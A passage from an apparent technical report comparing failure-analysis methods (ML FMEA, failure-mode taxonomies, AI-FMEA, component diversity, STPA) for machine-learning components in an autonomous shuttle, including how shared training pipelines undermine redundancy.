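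Salay and colleagues are right about the effects side of the table, since a wrong steering angle moves the wheels the same way whatever caused it. Burton's model is more useful for the other columns. Burton suggests treating insufficiencies as the failure modes and judging measures that suppress the causes during design separately from measures that stop the remaining errors during operation. That division would also separate the shuttle's two meanings of detection.

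### Other lists of failures

In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) start from what a function should deliver. The German and American car industries' FMEA handbook lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. The researchers add "early" and sort the failures by type of output. For example, a distance in metres can be too large, but the reading of a speed-limit sign can only be right, wrong or missing.

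The list has been applied to a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs. If the software reads an 80 sign as 30, the car may brake hard, which drivers of real cars have complained about. If it reads the sign correctly but overestimates the distance to it, the car will slow down too late. The second mistake is easy to overlook when a table has only a row for "sign misread".

A weakness of the list for safety work is that it counts every wrong sign value as a "partial function", so reading 80 as 30 falls into the same category as reading 50 as 60. The case study also stops before the effects column, so it shows that engineers can classify the failures but not that the classification makes a car safer. Campean and colleagues treat errors in the sign's value and in its distance as independent, although a branch across the sign could easily cause both, and they advise analysts to allow for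 any correlation.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes the broadest list, an AI-FMEA for everything from image classifiers to groups of AI agents. It lists causes, detection signals and controls for each of 12 failure modes, but no scores. One row covers drift, which happens when new sensors or users make the inputs differ from the training data. Engineers can detect drift by rerunning a fixed set of test cases and watching for new errors.

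Some signals in the list would not help a moving machine. The sign of an overconfident model is "high-confidence errors", which someone can count only after learning the right answers, but the shuttle has only half a second to react. Elsewhere in the paper, Pan and colleagues describe better measures, including the number of dangerous actions missed, the burden of false alarms and the time needed to detect and contain a failure.

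The paper also cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warns against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components are independent. But none of the table's 12 rows covers failures shared across components, so an engineer who used only the table would miss the failure most relevant to redundancy.

Delseny and colleagues address shared failures directly, with a table of five ways to make two learned components differ.

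| What differs | What the difference protects against |
|---|---|
| Training data | Corrupted or noisy data |
| Type of model | Weaknesses of one type |
| Software framework | Faults in the framework |
| Sensor inputs | Local weaknesses of a component |
| Hardware | Hardware failures |

The shuttle's two controllers differ only in the last row, and even there they are separate copies of the same hardware. Delseny and colleagues say that how to estimate the protection such differences give is an open problem. The two channels would differ more if the second used ordinary software, but Delseny and colleagues note that engineers usually choose machine learning for tasks that no other method does as well.

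### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on the commands that control a machine. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, developed it at MIT. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of every controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might do any of these things.

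The table applies this to the shuttle's command to brake hard. The shuttle is travelling at 15 metres a second, and every part of it is working.

| Unsafe control action | When it is dangerous | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Controller doesn't brake | A person is in the lane ahead | The network reports an empty lane |
| Controller brakes | The lane is clear and a car is close behind | The network reports a shadow as a person |
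| Controller brakes too late | A person is 30 metres ahead and more than half a second has passed | The monitor waits for 20 suspicious images in a row |
| Controller releases the brakes too soon | The bus is still rolling towards the person | The network loses track of her at close range |

None of these rows requires a broken part, so the confident mistake that fitted badly into the shuttle's failure table fits easily here. The method also suits the two pedestrian accidents. Uber's one-second delay is a brake command given too late, and Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre is a command to move given when moving was dangerous. This is easier to see in hindsight, because an analyst at Cruise would still have had to think of a person being under the car.

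An ordinary FMEA of the same brakes would contain different rows. For a corroded-through cable to a standby brake motor, the FMEA analyst gives the failure a rate, marks it as latent and sets a test interval. The STPA analyst may find the same fault when asking why the brakes might not carry out a correct command, but STPA doesn't supply a rate or a test interval. An audit of a machine with learned components needs both analyses, since a fault in either the cable or the network can leave the bus without brakes.

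Engineers have begun to use STPA on learned systems. The 2022 study applied it to an aircraft with a filter that corrects a neural network's commands, and Schmitt and colleagues mention a 2024 application to the development of an AI chatbot.

### Which methods expose shared causes and untested detection

| Method | Does it reveal a cause shared by two channels? | Does it require evidence that detection works? |
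|---|---|---|
| ML FMEA | Only if someone completes a table for each channel and compares them | No, a score is enough |
| Extended function failure modes | Only if both channels depend on the same earlier function | Analysts list verification methods, without a success rate |
| Burton's causal model | Only if someone compares the causes for both models | Yes, analysts judge how effective each measure is |
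| AI-FMEA | Not in its rows | Not in its rows, though the text proposes suitable measures |
| Table of differences between components | Yes, for five kinds of sharing | No |
| STPA | Yes, if the diagram includes what the channels share | Analysts examine the feedback but needn't measure how often it is right |

The gap in the detection column is easier to close. An auditor can refuse a bare score and ask for the number of dangerous errors in the test, the number detected and the time each detection took. If a monitor caught 95 of 100 errors within 0.4 seconds, the entry should contain those figures. A reader can then work out that the monitor's true detection rate could be as low as about 89%.

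### Two training pipelines side by side

Finding shared causes takes more work, but the eleven steps are a convenient way to organize it. Suppose the shuttle's maker replaces the second copy of the camera network with a network that uses lidar. The auditor fills in the pipeline steps for both networks and looks for matching entries. The example entries are invented and leave out three steps where the networks have nothing in common.

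| Step | Camera network | Lidar network | Mistake that would reach both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data requests | Safety team's list of scenes | The same list | The list omits roadworks |
| 2. Collection | Three buses, April to June | The same drives | The buses record no snow |
| 4. Validation of data | A large offline model rejects odd images | Software deletes the matching lidar scans | The model rejects the rare scenes that both networks need |
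| 5. Preprocessing | A contractor outlines objects in the images | Software copies the outlines onto the lidar points | The contractor overlooks people in dark clothing |
| 6. Training | Framework X | Framework X | The framework has a bug |
| 9. Deployment | Compiler Y | Compiler Y | The compiler changes some results |
| 10. Validation of model | Drives from the last week of June | The same drives | The test has no snow either |
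| 11. Feedback | Incident reports from remote staff | The same reports | Staff don't report near misses that they never see |

These networks use different sensors and different types of model, and one learned from images while the other learned from laser scans. Salay and colleagues recommend redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so the shuttle's maker could claim to have followed their advice. The claim would be weak, though, because both training sets contain the contractor's mistakes, as the preprocessing row shows.

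Shared labels can also hide the joint failures an auditor is trying to count. Say the test drives contain 10,000 pedestrians and the contractor has overlooked 200 of them. Both networks learned from the same contractor's labels to ignore such people, so both miss all 200, and the test counts these misses as correct. Both networks also miss the same five of the other 9,800 pedestrians. The company reports a joint miss rate of 0.05%, but the true rate is about 2%, roughly 40 times as high.

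A second team could check for this by independently labeling 150 randomly chosen pedestrians from the raw lidar scans and images, which would give it about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the contractor overlooked. To choose the pedestrians fairly, the team has to search random stretches of the recordings instead of starting from the contractor's list.

Some good practices for training a single network create couplings between two networks. Schmitt and colleagues recommend comparing sensors to correct timing errors, bridge gaps in the data and check alignment. This should improve each network's data. But if engineers use the camera to decide which lidar scans are valid, a weakness of the camera can shape what the lidar network learns. In a redundant design, engineers should record each such comparison as a shared entry and keep some lidar data unfiltered by the camera.

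The comparison identifies possible couplings but doesn't measure how much each one matters. Training pairs of small image classifiers on separate images lowered their failure correlation without making the pairs safer, so the maker still has to count joint failures after separating the pipelines. The maker should also repeat the comparison at every retraining, because a team under time pressure may borrow the other channel's data to fix a problem. The two networks would then have data in common that they didn't have when the auditor approved them.

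Suppliers may refuse to disclose where their data or pretrained models came from, which would leave some cells empty. An auditor could treat an empty cell as shared until the supplier shows otherwise, much as the FAA does with failures that may be linked.
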